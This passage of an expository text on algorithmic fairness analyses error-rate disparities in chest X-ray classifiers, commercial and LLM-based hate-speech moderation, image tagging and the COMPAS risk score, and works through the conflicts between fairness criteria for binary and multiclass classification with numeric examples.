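In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined CheXzero, a model trained on the Boston X-rays and their reports, without disease labels. It checks for a disease by comparing an image with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". The researchers tested it on the three collections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used and on two more, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam.

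In the Boston data, women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 again had higher underdiagnosis rates on "no finding", and the rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 points. For disease labels, the researchers measured underdiagnosis by the false negative rate. They selected 48 findings in PadChest that had more than 100 cases each and on which the model had an AUC of at least 0.7. The false negative rates of men and women differed by more than 5 points on 31 of these findings, with the largest difference, 24.1 points, on "multiple nodules". The rates of patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points on 45 of the 48.

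Some of these gaps are less certain than they look. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points for "multiple nodules", which had only 102 cases. If half were women, a difference between two groups of 51 would have a margin of error of roughly 15 to 20 points. Even if the model were equally good for both sexes, a finding with so few cases would show a gap of more than 5 points over half the time. The count of 31 therefore probably includes some chance differences, though findings with many more cases would be less affected. For "tracheostomy tube", the gap between the two age groups was 100 points, so the model found every tube in one group and none in the other. That is hard to explain unless one group had very few cases.

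The comparison with radiologists used 666 CheXpert images. The model was at least as good as three board-certified radiologists at detecting three conditions, including pleural effusion, but its false negative rates differed more between groups than theirs did. The radiologists read the same images, so if disease were simply harder to see in some groups, their error rates should have differed too. The numbers are again small. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert, which would mean about 36 of the 666 images, and only those that show the disease in question count towards the false negative rate.

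Yang and colleagues partly answer the objection from Bernhardt and colleagues. For CheXpert and VinDr they used labels assigned by radiologists, so errors by report-reading software cannot explain those gaps. Yang and colleagues describe physicians annotating PadChest's images, but Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, explain that the labels are tags attached to the written reports. If the original radiologist overlooked a disease, the tags would omit it too. CheXzero was trained on reports that may contain the same oversights.

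The objection about thresholds still applies, because Yang and colleagues used one threshold per finding for all patients, and their own tests on the Boston data found that prevalence differed significantly between groups. Their best answer is the comparison with radiologists, but if those radiologists tended to miss the same things as the colleagues who set the reference labels, they would seem fairer than they were.

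A balanced test set removes differences in prevalence from the test, but not from the training data. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, tested a pneumonia classifier on 250 men and 250 women with pneumonia and the same numbers without it. The classifier detected pneumonia in 205 of the men and 200 of the women who had it, and wrongly flagged 55 men and 73 women who didn't. Women therefore faced more overdiagnosis of pneumonia, while the difference in missed cases was small enough to be due to chance. Results for "no finding" don't necessarily carry over to individual diseases.

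### Equal ranking, unequal errors

The strongest recent evidence on where the gaps arise comes from Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They tested whether classifiers are worse at distinguishing sick from healthy patients in some groups, or are about equally accurate at this but give some groups higher scores. They built a chest X-ray classifier for each of 13 findings on top of each of nine pre-trained image models, 117 in all, and set each threshold to catch 80% of true cases in separate validation data. They then compared race groups within each hospital so that differences between hospitals would not be mistaken for differences between groups.

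| | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant race gap in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Classifiers with a significant race gap in false negative rate | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Classifiers with a significant race gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate between the highest and lowest race groups | 12 points | 6 points |
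| Median gap expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

The gaps in false positives did not depend on one kind of image model. Among patients of similar age whose X-rays had the same view, the race gap was still significant in 88 of the 117 classifiers, which counts against explaining it by population shift in age alone. The classifiers also often ranked patients less well in some age groups. Within hospitals, the age gap in AUC was significant for 64 of the classifiers.

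The labels here were diseases, so false positives were false alarms. The study found no significant race gap in missed disease, but its test for that gap was weaker than its test for false alarms, because fewer images show a given disease than lack it. The race group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most misses, as we would expect if its disease scores were lower overall. For "no finding", Lotfinia and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sutariya and Petersen, which used one X-ray per patient from the Boston data. In that study too, the false positive rate differed significantly between race groups, but the AUC did not.

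A gap that isn't statistically significant can still be real. In the Boston data, the typical test could detect only AUC gaps larger than about 0.08, and the median gap was 0.06, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. But the results fit the explanation Bernhardt and colleagues had proposed, that much of the race gap comes from applying one threshold to groups whose scores differ.

The scores may differ partly because the classifier can infer a patient's group from the image. Askari and Golnari tested this by removing the information about age, race and sex that a linear model could extract from the image features. With one set of features, the underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 fell from 17 points to 5, but with another it fell only from 14 to 10. The gap between Black and white patients fell from about 10 points to 4 with the first set, a change that could be due to chance, and hardly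 changed with the second. The removal was incomplete, so some of the remaining gap may depend on group information.

These results don't show whether the higher "no finding" scores come from better health or from overlooked disease. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) deliberately mislabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the altered labels, and tested them on the original ones. Accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group when that group was easy to recognise from the image, and did not fall significantly for any group when it was hard to recognise. Age, race and sex were all easy to recognise from the chest X-rays, with AUCs of at least 0.92, so biased records could cause classifiers trained on these collections to underdiagnose.

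They could do so without changing the ranking, since labels missing at random mainly lower a group's disease scores and can leave their order intact. The result would look much like what Lotfinia and colleagues found. To distinguish overlooked disease from better health, researchers need enough patients in each group with labels that do not depend on the original X-ray reading, such as those from later scans or confirmed diagnoses.

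## Hate-speech filters and image tags: labels about social groups

Unlike "pneumonia", "hate speech" is defined by reference to social groups. The term usually covers language that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality, so whether the label applies depends on what a text implies about a group. When a filter flags a harmless text, it silences someone who may belong to that group or be defending it, and when it misses an attack, members of the group stay exposed to it.

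The same group can suffer both kinds of error. A filter that reacts to the word "gay" may remove a man's post about his wedding and leave up a coded insult to gay people that never uses the word. The false positive harms the writer, and the false negative the people written about. Test collections usually record whom a text is about but not who wrote it, so researchers can measure errors on texts about a group more easily than errors on texts by its members.

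### Five moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services that websites use to screen comments. The customer sends a text, the service returns scores for categories such as "insult" or "hate", and the customer decides which scores are high enough to act on. One of the five was Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. The others came from Amazon, Google's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI.

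Between March and August 2024 the researchers sent these services about five million queries. They used four labeled collections of English texts and aimed for equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments consists of long comments and HateXplain of short posts, and the hate in both is mostly explicit. SBIC and ToxiGen concentrate on stereotypes and insinuation, and a language model generated part of ToxiGen. Each cell below gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate.

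| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

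OpenAI's two error rates on ToxiGen imply an accuracy of 81%, but the paper reports 70%, so at least one of the three reported numbers is wrong.

Perspective and Google's service could fail in opposite directions. On ToxiGen, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On Civil Comments, Google's service wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless texts and missed 1.8% of the hateful ones. Most real comment sections contain a much larger share of harmless text than these datasets, so Google's false positives would be a bigger problem there. If 100 of 10,000 comments were hateful, a service with Google's error rates on Civil Comments would catch 98 of them and also flag about 5,780 harmless ones.

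Error rates depended as much on the kind of text as on the service. Every service had its highest false positive rate on HateXplain, and every service missed a larger share of the hate in SBIC and ToxiGen than in the two collections of explicit hate. Jigsaw's documentation reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. The audit found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, a collection Jigsaw had published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three.

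Thresholds explain part of the problem. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, about the same as for the enlarged-heart label in the student X-ray project. By the same rough estimate, a balanced threshold would give false positive and false negative rates of about 25% each. Perspective could therefore distinguish much of the implicit hate from harmless text, but its scores for the hateful texts were too low for them to be flagged.

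The most extreme result came from 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful. Google's service flagged 385 of them, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues report that its false positive rate reached 99% on ToxiGen, and they single out texts about Jewish and disabled people.

The service may not have mistaken those texts for hate. The paper lists 16 categories for Google's service, including "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Firearms & weapons". The researchers looked for the categories that best matched each collection and used the highest score. If they included the topic categories, a neutral sentence about Judaism would have counted as flagged because it was about religion.

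Several results fit this explanation. On ToxiGen, Google's scores were worst at separating hateful from harmless texts about disabled, Jewish and Muslim people. The words that contributed most to Google's false positives included "hindu", "christians", "tax" and "weapon". A website that blocked every comment scoring high in any category would still silence these groups, but ignoring the topic categories could largely fix the problem.

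### How one filter makes both errors

To test whether the services react to the mere mention of a group, Hartmann and colleagues changed one term at a time in otherwise identical sentences. They used 34 pairs of neutral terms, such as "gay" and "straight", in 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. The paper illustrates the method with the sentence "Being ___ is fun" and gives these average scores for it across the services.

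| Term | Score | Comparison term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 |
| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 |
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 |
| Female | 0.16 | Male | 0.18 |

Across the full test, the strongest bias was against LGBTQIA+ people, and it appeared in every service. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader term. The gaps were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words had already raised the score close to its maximum.

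The size of a gap also depends on which word is used for comparison. In the example, "Black" scored slightly lower than "White", which looks like an absence of bias, but both scored far above "Male". A gap near zero can mean that both words raise the score. This could also explain why the test found little bias against Muslims in Google's service, which puzzled the researchers because they had expected a strong bias. The test compared Muslims with Christians, and a category for religion would respond to both.

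The researchers then hid different combinations of words in each misclassified text, recorded how the score changed, and used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the score among the words. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" contributed most to OpenAI's false positives. In the hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score. Because the researchers analysed only errors, these results don't show how often the same words helped a service reach the right answer.

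A filter can learn from its training data to treat any mention of a group as a sign of hate. Annotators had labelled as hateful 97% of the HateXplain sentences that contained one of the researchers' terms for Muslims. A filter trained on such sentences could flag every one that mentioned Muslims and be right 97% of the time. It would also flag every harmless sentence that mentioned Muslims, and it would miss attacks that referred to them in code. This single cause would account for both errors, but it remains an inference because the services' training data are not public.

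Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of the false positives. Counter-speech, which quotes or describes hate to oppose it, made up 6% to 9%. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the false negatives, and unfamiliar or coded names for a group accounted for another 8% to 15%. The two researchers saw the word-by-word scores while sorting, so their counts are not independent evidence that identity words caused the errors.

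They also disagreed with many of the original labels. Depending on the service, they considered 11% to 24% of the supposed false positives hateful or too unclear to judge, and 19% to 30% of the supposed misses harmless or unclear. The true error rates could therefore be noticeably lower than those in the table, but even with corrections of this size, Perspective's 75% miss rate on ToxiGen would still be poor.

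Both kinds of error affected LGBTQIA+ people. The services scored text too high when it contained words that name them and, according to the researchers, were especially poor at detecting implicit hate against them. For Asian and Latino people, the services mostly erred by missing hate, and words for these groups often lowered the score relative to "white". The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few attacks on these groups for the services to learn to associate the words with hate.

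### Moderation since the audit

Several of these services have changed or are about to close. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. On March 15, 2027, Microsoft will retire the service in the audit, which it has replaced with Azure AI Content Safety. Google Cloud and AWS (Amazon's cloud business) still publish instructions for using their tools, in *Moderate text* and *DetectToxicContent*. The change described in AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* closes three related features to new customers but does not affect toxicity detection.

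OpenAI's service still runs, but under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind it can change without users noticing. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* because it prevents researchers from repeating a measurement. Perspective had the same problem: after Jigsaw retrained it without a clear record of the change, it labelled 49% fewer items in a standard set of test prompts "toxic" than before.

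Perspective's errors may outlast the service because AI developers, including Google and DeepMind, used it to remove toxic text from the data on which they trained language models. It flagged too much African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride or affection), so the filter removed such text disproportionately. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that the resulting models understand these communities less well. Researchers often used Perspective to grade the finished models too, but this test could not reveal what the filter had removed.

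The identity-word problem was still visible in 2026. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested filters on text written by language models. Among the texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so 85% of its flags were mistakes. One of the wrongly flagged texts began "Gay people are awesome". The 85% depends on the mix of hateful and harmless texts in the collection.

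Platforms are increasingly turning to language models, which can follow written rules and explain their decisions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four such models, all from Chinese companies, in September 2026. It used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, and focused on 421 templates worded identically for seven groups. Since only the group changes, a difference in errors can't come from one group having harder sentences.

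All four models had an average accuracy of at least 95% across hateful and harmless sentences. But Hy4 Preview's false negative rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for sentences about women than for those about the other groups on average. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the hateful sentences about women.

The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. Hy4 Preview's explanations described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates the researchers compared for that model. The reason a model gives may not be what produced its decision, but it may still persuade a moderator.

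Some of the gap may reflect a difference in meaning. HateCheck counts "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hate speech. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a careful reader might judge the two threats differently. This doesn't explain why Hy4 Preview also did not flag "Women are just so sickening."

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but not immigration status. The gap for women fell only to 6.7 points for Hy4 Preview and 2.6 for DeepSeek Flash, and both changes could be due to chance. Hy4 Preview's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list.

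The false positives had a different cause. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared only identical templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives for this group contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The higher rate came mostly from misclassifying reclaimed slurs, but this still harms people who use such words.

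Reclaimed slurs are hard to classify because the same words can express affection or contempt. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four built for moderation on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, annotated by at least five members of the relevant community. None of the models reliably matched the communities' annotations, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Including definitions in the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

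The annotators had an advantage because the question told them to suppose that the author belonged to the group. A moderation system usually doesn't know whether the author does, and the same post can be friendly from one author and abusive from another. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also generations behind the current ones.

*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language models also had limited ability to detect nuanced hate and implicit gender and racial bias. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini by having them judge texts in the persona of someone from a particular group. They generally classified texts more accurately when the persona belonged to the group under attack, which suggests that a model's default perspective affects what it classifies as hate.

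### When the label is the group

Some classifiers predict which group a text concerns, whether or not the text is hateful. In *Fairly Accurate*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025) built a multi-label classifier with labels such as "Asian", "Black" and "Latinx". One sentence in their data, about hiring discrimination against women and non-white people, has six of the seven racial and ethnic labels they show. A platform could use the predicted labels to choose how to screen each post, since wording that is harmless about one group may insult another.

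When labels name social groups, a disparity in errors between labels is also a disparity between groups. Gupta and colleagues argue that confusing two such labels is equally bad in either direction, whether a post about Latino people is mistaken for one about Black people or the reverse. They contrast this with decisions about loans or prison sentences, where one type of error usually does more harm than the other.

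They therefore aim for accuracy parity, meaning equal accuracy on every group's label, and reject equalized odds, which would equalise each type of error separately. They prove that a classifier can't satisfy both criteria under realistic conditions, such as unequal base rates. Their training method adds a penalty to the classifier's loss, equal to the sum of the squared differences in average error between every pair of groups (21 pairs for seven groups). They report that this narrowed the gaps between groups while overall accuracy stayed competitive.

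As in the earlier triage example, a classifier can be equally accurate across labels and still treat people very unequally. Suppose 2% of posts concern Pacific Islanders and 30% concern Black people. A classifier that never assigns "Pacific Islander" is 98% accurate on that label. If it is also 98% accurate on "Black", it satisfies accuracy parity, even though it finds at least 93% of the posts about Black people and none of those about Pacific Islanders.

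The claim that both errors are equally bad is most convincing when the classifier mistakes one group for another. But a multi-label classifier can also add one label without dropping another. If the platform uses the labels to decide which checks to run, an unnecessary label leads to an extra check, while a missing one may leave nobody looking for the abuse that group typically faces.

### Image tags and representational harm

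Image tagging software attaches words to photographs so that people can search their albums or hear a description of a picture. A wrong tag can do harm even though it rarely leads to anyone being denied a job or a loan. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) draw on a distinction between allocational and representational harms. An allocational harm unfairly deprives members of a group of an opportunity or resource, such as medical treatment. A representational harm lowers a group's standing by influencing what people believe about it. This affects all members of the group, including those who never appear in a picture.

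Katzman and colleagues describe four representational harms, which correspond only loosely to false positives and false negatives.

| Harm | Meaning | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treating a social group as natural and fixed | Sorting every face into "man" or "woman" | Possibly none |
| Stereotyping | Repeating an overgeneralised belief about a group | Tagging a female doctor "nurse" | False positive on "nurse", often with a false negative on "doctor" |
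| Demeaning | Suggesting that a group deserves less respect | Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" | Usually a false positive |
| Erasing | Failing to recognise a group or its culture | Withholding "person" from someone in a hijab | Usually a false negative |

All four harms can occur without a measurable error. Some taggers tend to describe men by profession and women by appearance. Each tag may be correct, but together they repeat a stereotype. A tagger without a "menorah" tag can never label one, but error rates calculated only for the available tags won't show the omission. A gender classifier that agrees with every label in its test data still gives users the impression that anyone can read gender from a face. It also takes away people's ability to say for themselves who they are, which Katzman and colleagues treat as a separate harm to the individual.

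In the best-known case of a demeaning tag, Google Photos labeled pictures of two Black people "gorillas" in 2015. This false positive on "gorilla" was harmful because racists have long compared Black people to gorillas. The harm would still have been unequal if the software had made the same mistake equally often with white people. An error's frequency is also a poor guide to its harm. This one instance insulted millions of people, though an error that affects one photograph in a million would be too rare to notice in almost any table of error rates.

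In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which software gives a picture of a person no tag that identifies a human being. They sent 597 portraits to taggers from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, Imagga, Microsoft and IBM (Watson). The portraits had the same background, and everyone in them wore a grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, so clothing and background could not explain differences between groups.

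Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers recognised a person in every portrait. Watson failed to do so in 1, Imagga in 8 and Clarifai in 12. Google's tagger gave no tag for a person to 492 of the portraits, or 82%.

| Portraits without a human tag from Google | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 56 of 57 | 40 of 52 |
| Black | 91 of 104 | 68 of 93 |
| Latina or Latino | 56 of 56 | 31 of 52 |
| White | 86 of 90 | 64 of 93 |
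| All | 289 of 307 (94%) | 203 of 290 (70%) |

Barlas and colleagues conclude that Black women had the highest error rates. That fits the results for Imagga, where Black women accounted for five of the eight failures, but not those for Google. Black women had the most portraits without a human tag in Google's results only because they were the largest group. Google gave no human tag to 88% of their portraits, the lowest rate among the women, and the main difference in its results was between women and men.

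A racial difference does appear in the most complete failures. Google gave most of the 492 portraits at least the tag "face", but it gave ten neither "face" nor a human tag. All ten showed Black people, nine of them women. Black people appeared in a third of the portraits, so this is very unlikely to be due to chance. Clarifai also tagged two portraits "no person", both of Black people, although it tagged both "face" as well.

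Whether each missing tag was an error depends on what tags are for. Katzman and colleagues point out that image tagging is supposed to describe what is important in a picture, not list everything in it. If a tagger returns "face" for a close-up portrait, "person" may be too obvious to need its own tag. This could excuse many of the 492 omissions, but it doesn't explain why the tagger treated women and men differently when the portraits were otherwise similar.

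Reducing one representational harm can increase another. Suppose a tagger sometimes applies a religious group's tag to the wrong people or objects. Raising the tag's threshold would prevent some of these demeaning mistakes, but the tagger would recognise the group less often. Removing the tag would prevent all of them but erase the group from the tagger's vocabulary. Both changes make the usual trade of false positives for false negatives, but here the two errors cause different harms, so there is no common unit for comparing them.

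The same conflict affects tags for gender or race. Removing them avoids suggesting that software can read identity from a face, and makes it harder to single people out for surveillance or violence. But a tagger without them might label a photo of a women's suffrage march "people", "walking" and "street", leaving out what the march was about. Giving every group the same distribution of tags would reduce stereotyping, but could also hide real differences in how people live and are treated.

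Filtering out degrading pictures can cause similar harm. A platform needs a classifier to find and remove pornography that demeans women, and that classifier will also have false positives. When the blogging platform Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities.

Katzman and colleagues suggest that the right balance depends partly on who uses the tags. A social media company might drop a tag that could insult people, since its users can see the pictures themselves. Developers of a tool that describes photographs to blind people might keep the same tag and accept some mistakes, because without it their users could miss information they have no other way to get.

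## Fairness criteria when there are more than two outcomes

A formal fairness criterion requires some rate from the confusion matrix to be the same in every group. Researchers first wrote such criteria for decisions with two outcomes, and four of those criteria matter most here.

| Criterion | What must be equal in every group |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
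| Equal opportunity | The share of people who merit the favourable outcome and receive it |
| Predictive parity | Precision |
| Treatment equality | The number of false negatives divided by the number of false positives |

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) defines treatment equality, the criterion closest to the pattern of over-applying a label to some people and missing it in others. Treatment equality compares groups by their ratio of false negatives to false positives. The ratio is below 1 when the classifier gives the label to too many of a group's members, and above 1 when it gives the label to too few.

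### COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts behind the best-known dispute over these criteria. The data come from Broward County, Florida, which used the COMPAS score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and counted defendants as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years.

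| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Labelled "higher risk" | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False negatives per false positive | 0.66 | 1.32 |

COMPAS labeled 273 more Black defendants "higher risk" than later reoffended, and 112 fewer white defendants than later reoffended. The label could lead to a defendant being denied pretrial release. Black defendants who did not reoffend were therefore more likely than their white counterparts to be burdened undeservedly, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than their Black counterparts to escape the label.

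*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how a gap in false positive rates becomes a difference in punishment. If a "higher risk" label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference in sentence between the groups, among people who would not reoffend, is that amount multiplied by the gap. The COMPAS gap is 21 percentage points, so a label that added 12 months would add about two and a half months more, on average, to the sentences of Black defendants who would not reoffend than to those of their white counterparts.

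Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a "higher risk" label was about equally likely to be right for a Black defendant and a white one. ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that defendants wrongly classified as future criminals see it very differently. Both sides had their numbers right. A judge who sees the label wants to know its precision, which is how often it is correct, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the false positive rate, which is the chance of getting the label anyway.

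Chouldechova found that a significant imbalance remained at a higher threshold than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. ProPublica's data also include too many reoffenders, 45.1% of all defendants instead of 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The excess hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it does change precision, as with the spam filter. With the same error rates and the corrected base rate, precision for all defendants would fall from 61% to about 52%.

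### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Take a group in which a share p of people will reoffend. Let FPR and FNR stand for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for precision. As a share of the whole group, the true positives are p × (1 − FNR) and the false positives are (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore

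(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the formula in Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them, and it depends only on the base rate. Suppose precision is 60% and the false negative rate is 35% in two groups of 1,000. In one group, 500 people will reoffend. The classifier correctly flags 325 of them and, at 60% precision, wrongly flags about 217 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 43%. In the other group, 400 will reoffend. The classifier correctly flags 260 of them and wrongly flags about 173 of the other 600, a false positive rate of 29%.

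Equalising the false positive rates would leave a difference in precision or the false negative rate instead. According to Berk and colleagues, both error rates can be equal across groups while precision also matches for both labels, "low risk" as well as "higher risk", only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier makes no mistakes.

Chouldechova calls the COMPAS gaps a direct consequence of predictive parity and unequal base rates. The formula supports this only in part. If both groups had the precision and false negative rate that COMPAS had for all defendants (61% and 37%), their base rates would imply false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A large gap in false positive rates would have remained, but the false negative rates would have been equal. In the real data, they differed by 20 points. The formula proves that the error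 rates could not all match, but it doesn't determine how large each gap had to be, or whether anyone could have built a classifier with these more even rates from the information COMPAS used.

Treatment equality conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. The ratio of false negatives to false positives equals [p/(1 − p)] × FNR/FPR, so it also depends on the base rate p. In a hypothetical example from Berk and colleagues about people released on parole, a classifier has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 40% for both men and women.

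| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on parole | 500 | 1,000 |
| Succeeded on parole | 500 | 500 |
| False negatives (failures predicted to succeed) | 200 | 400 |
| False positives (successes predicted to fail) | 200 | 200 |
| False negatives per false positive | 1 | 2 |

Equalized odds holds exactly, but the classifier predicts failure for the right number of women and for 200 too few men. Reducing the men's false negatives to 200 would make the ratios equal, but it would also cut the men's false negative rate to 20% while the women's stayed at 40%, so equalized odds would no longer hold.

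As a fairness test, the ratio is limited because it shows the direction of the errors but not their number. A group with 300 false negatives and 300 false positives has the same ratio as an equally large group with 3 of each.

### The same confusion matrix in every group

With more than two labels, a classifier that misses a person's true label can assign any of several wrong ones, and the criteria differ in how closely they track which one it assigns. Let r(X, j→k) be the share of people in group X with true label j who receive label k. For any two groups X and Y, the main criteria can take the following form.

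| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds | r(X, j→k) = r(Y, j→k) for all labels j and k |
| Equal diagonals | r(X, k→k) = r(Y, k→k) for every label k |
| Classwise equalized odds | Equal diagonals, and r(X, not k→k) = r(Y, not k→k) for every label k |
| Sensitive labels only | The classwise requirements, for chosen labels |
| Off-diagonal equality | r(X, j→k) = r(Y, j→k) whenever j and k differ |
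| Predictive parity | Equal precision for every label k |

Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, describe equalized odds as having the same confusion matrix in every group, with each row expressed as percentages of the cases with that true label. This definition does not require choosing a favourable label. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) accordingly applies the requirement to every combination of true and assigned label.

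This is the strictest of the common criteria based on error rates, yet the 1,000 cases near the beginning satisfied it when split into two equal groups, even though one group had more than twice as many errors as the other. An uneven split of the same cases shows that the direction of the errors can also differ between groups. Suppose 200 people belong to group X and 800 to group Y, and for each true label the classifier again assigns A, B and C at the same rates in both groups. Each cell below gives the numbers who received A, B and C, in that order.

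| True label | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57, 1, 2 (of 60) | 513, 9, 18 (of 540) |
| B | 18, 40, 2 (of 60) | 72, 160, 8 (of 240) |
| C | 40, 8, 32 (of 80) | 10, 2, 8 (of 20) |
| All | 115, 49, 36 (of 200) | 595, 171, 34 (of 800) |

The classifier mislabels 71 people in X (35.5%) and 119 in Y (14.9%), mainly because C has a 60% error rate and applies to 40% of X but only 2.5% of Y. If all three labels had the same error rate, both groups would too, whatever their mix of labels.

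In X, 80 people truly have C but only 36 receive it, while in Y, 20 have it and 34 receive it. The classifier therefore under-applies C to one group and over-applies it to the other, as COMPAS did with "higher risk", even though its confusion matrix is the same for both. If C were "emergency", X would have 48 missed emergencies, while Y, which is four times as large, would have 12.

Checking treatment equality would reveal this. Berk and colleagues note that three outcomes produce three ratios to compare, one for each label. For C, there are 12 false negatives per false positive in X and about 0.5 in Y. Predictive parity also fails, because a "C" label is correct 89% of the time in X and 24% in Y.

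Another approach compares labels with each other within one group. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) does this for nine labels and 24 groups defined by combinations of sex, age and ethnicity. For each group, it subtracts a chosen metric on one label from the same metric on another. In the example above, this would show a gap of 55 points between the error rates of A and C. But the gap would be the same in X and Y, so an auditor would still need to know how common each label is in each group to see that the gap harms X more.

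A classifier that has learned nothing can also satisfy equalized odds. One that gave everybody A would do so perfectly, while misclassifying 70% of X and 32.5% of Y. Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification*, include a baseline classifier that always predicts the most common label and has zero unfairness on all the metrics they consider.

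### Looser versions

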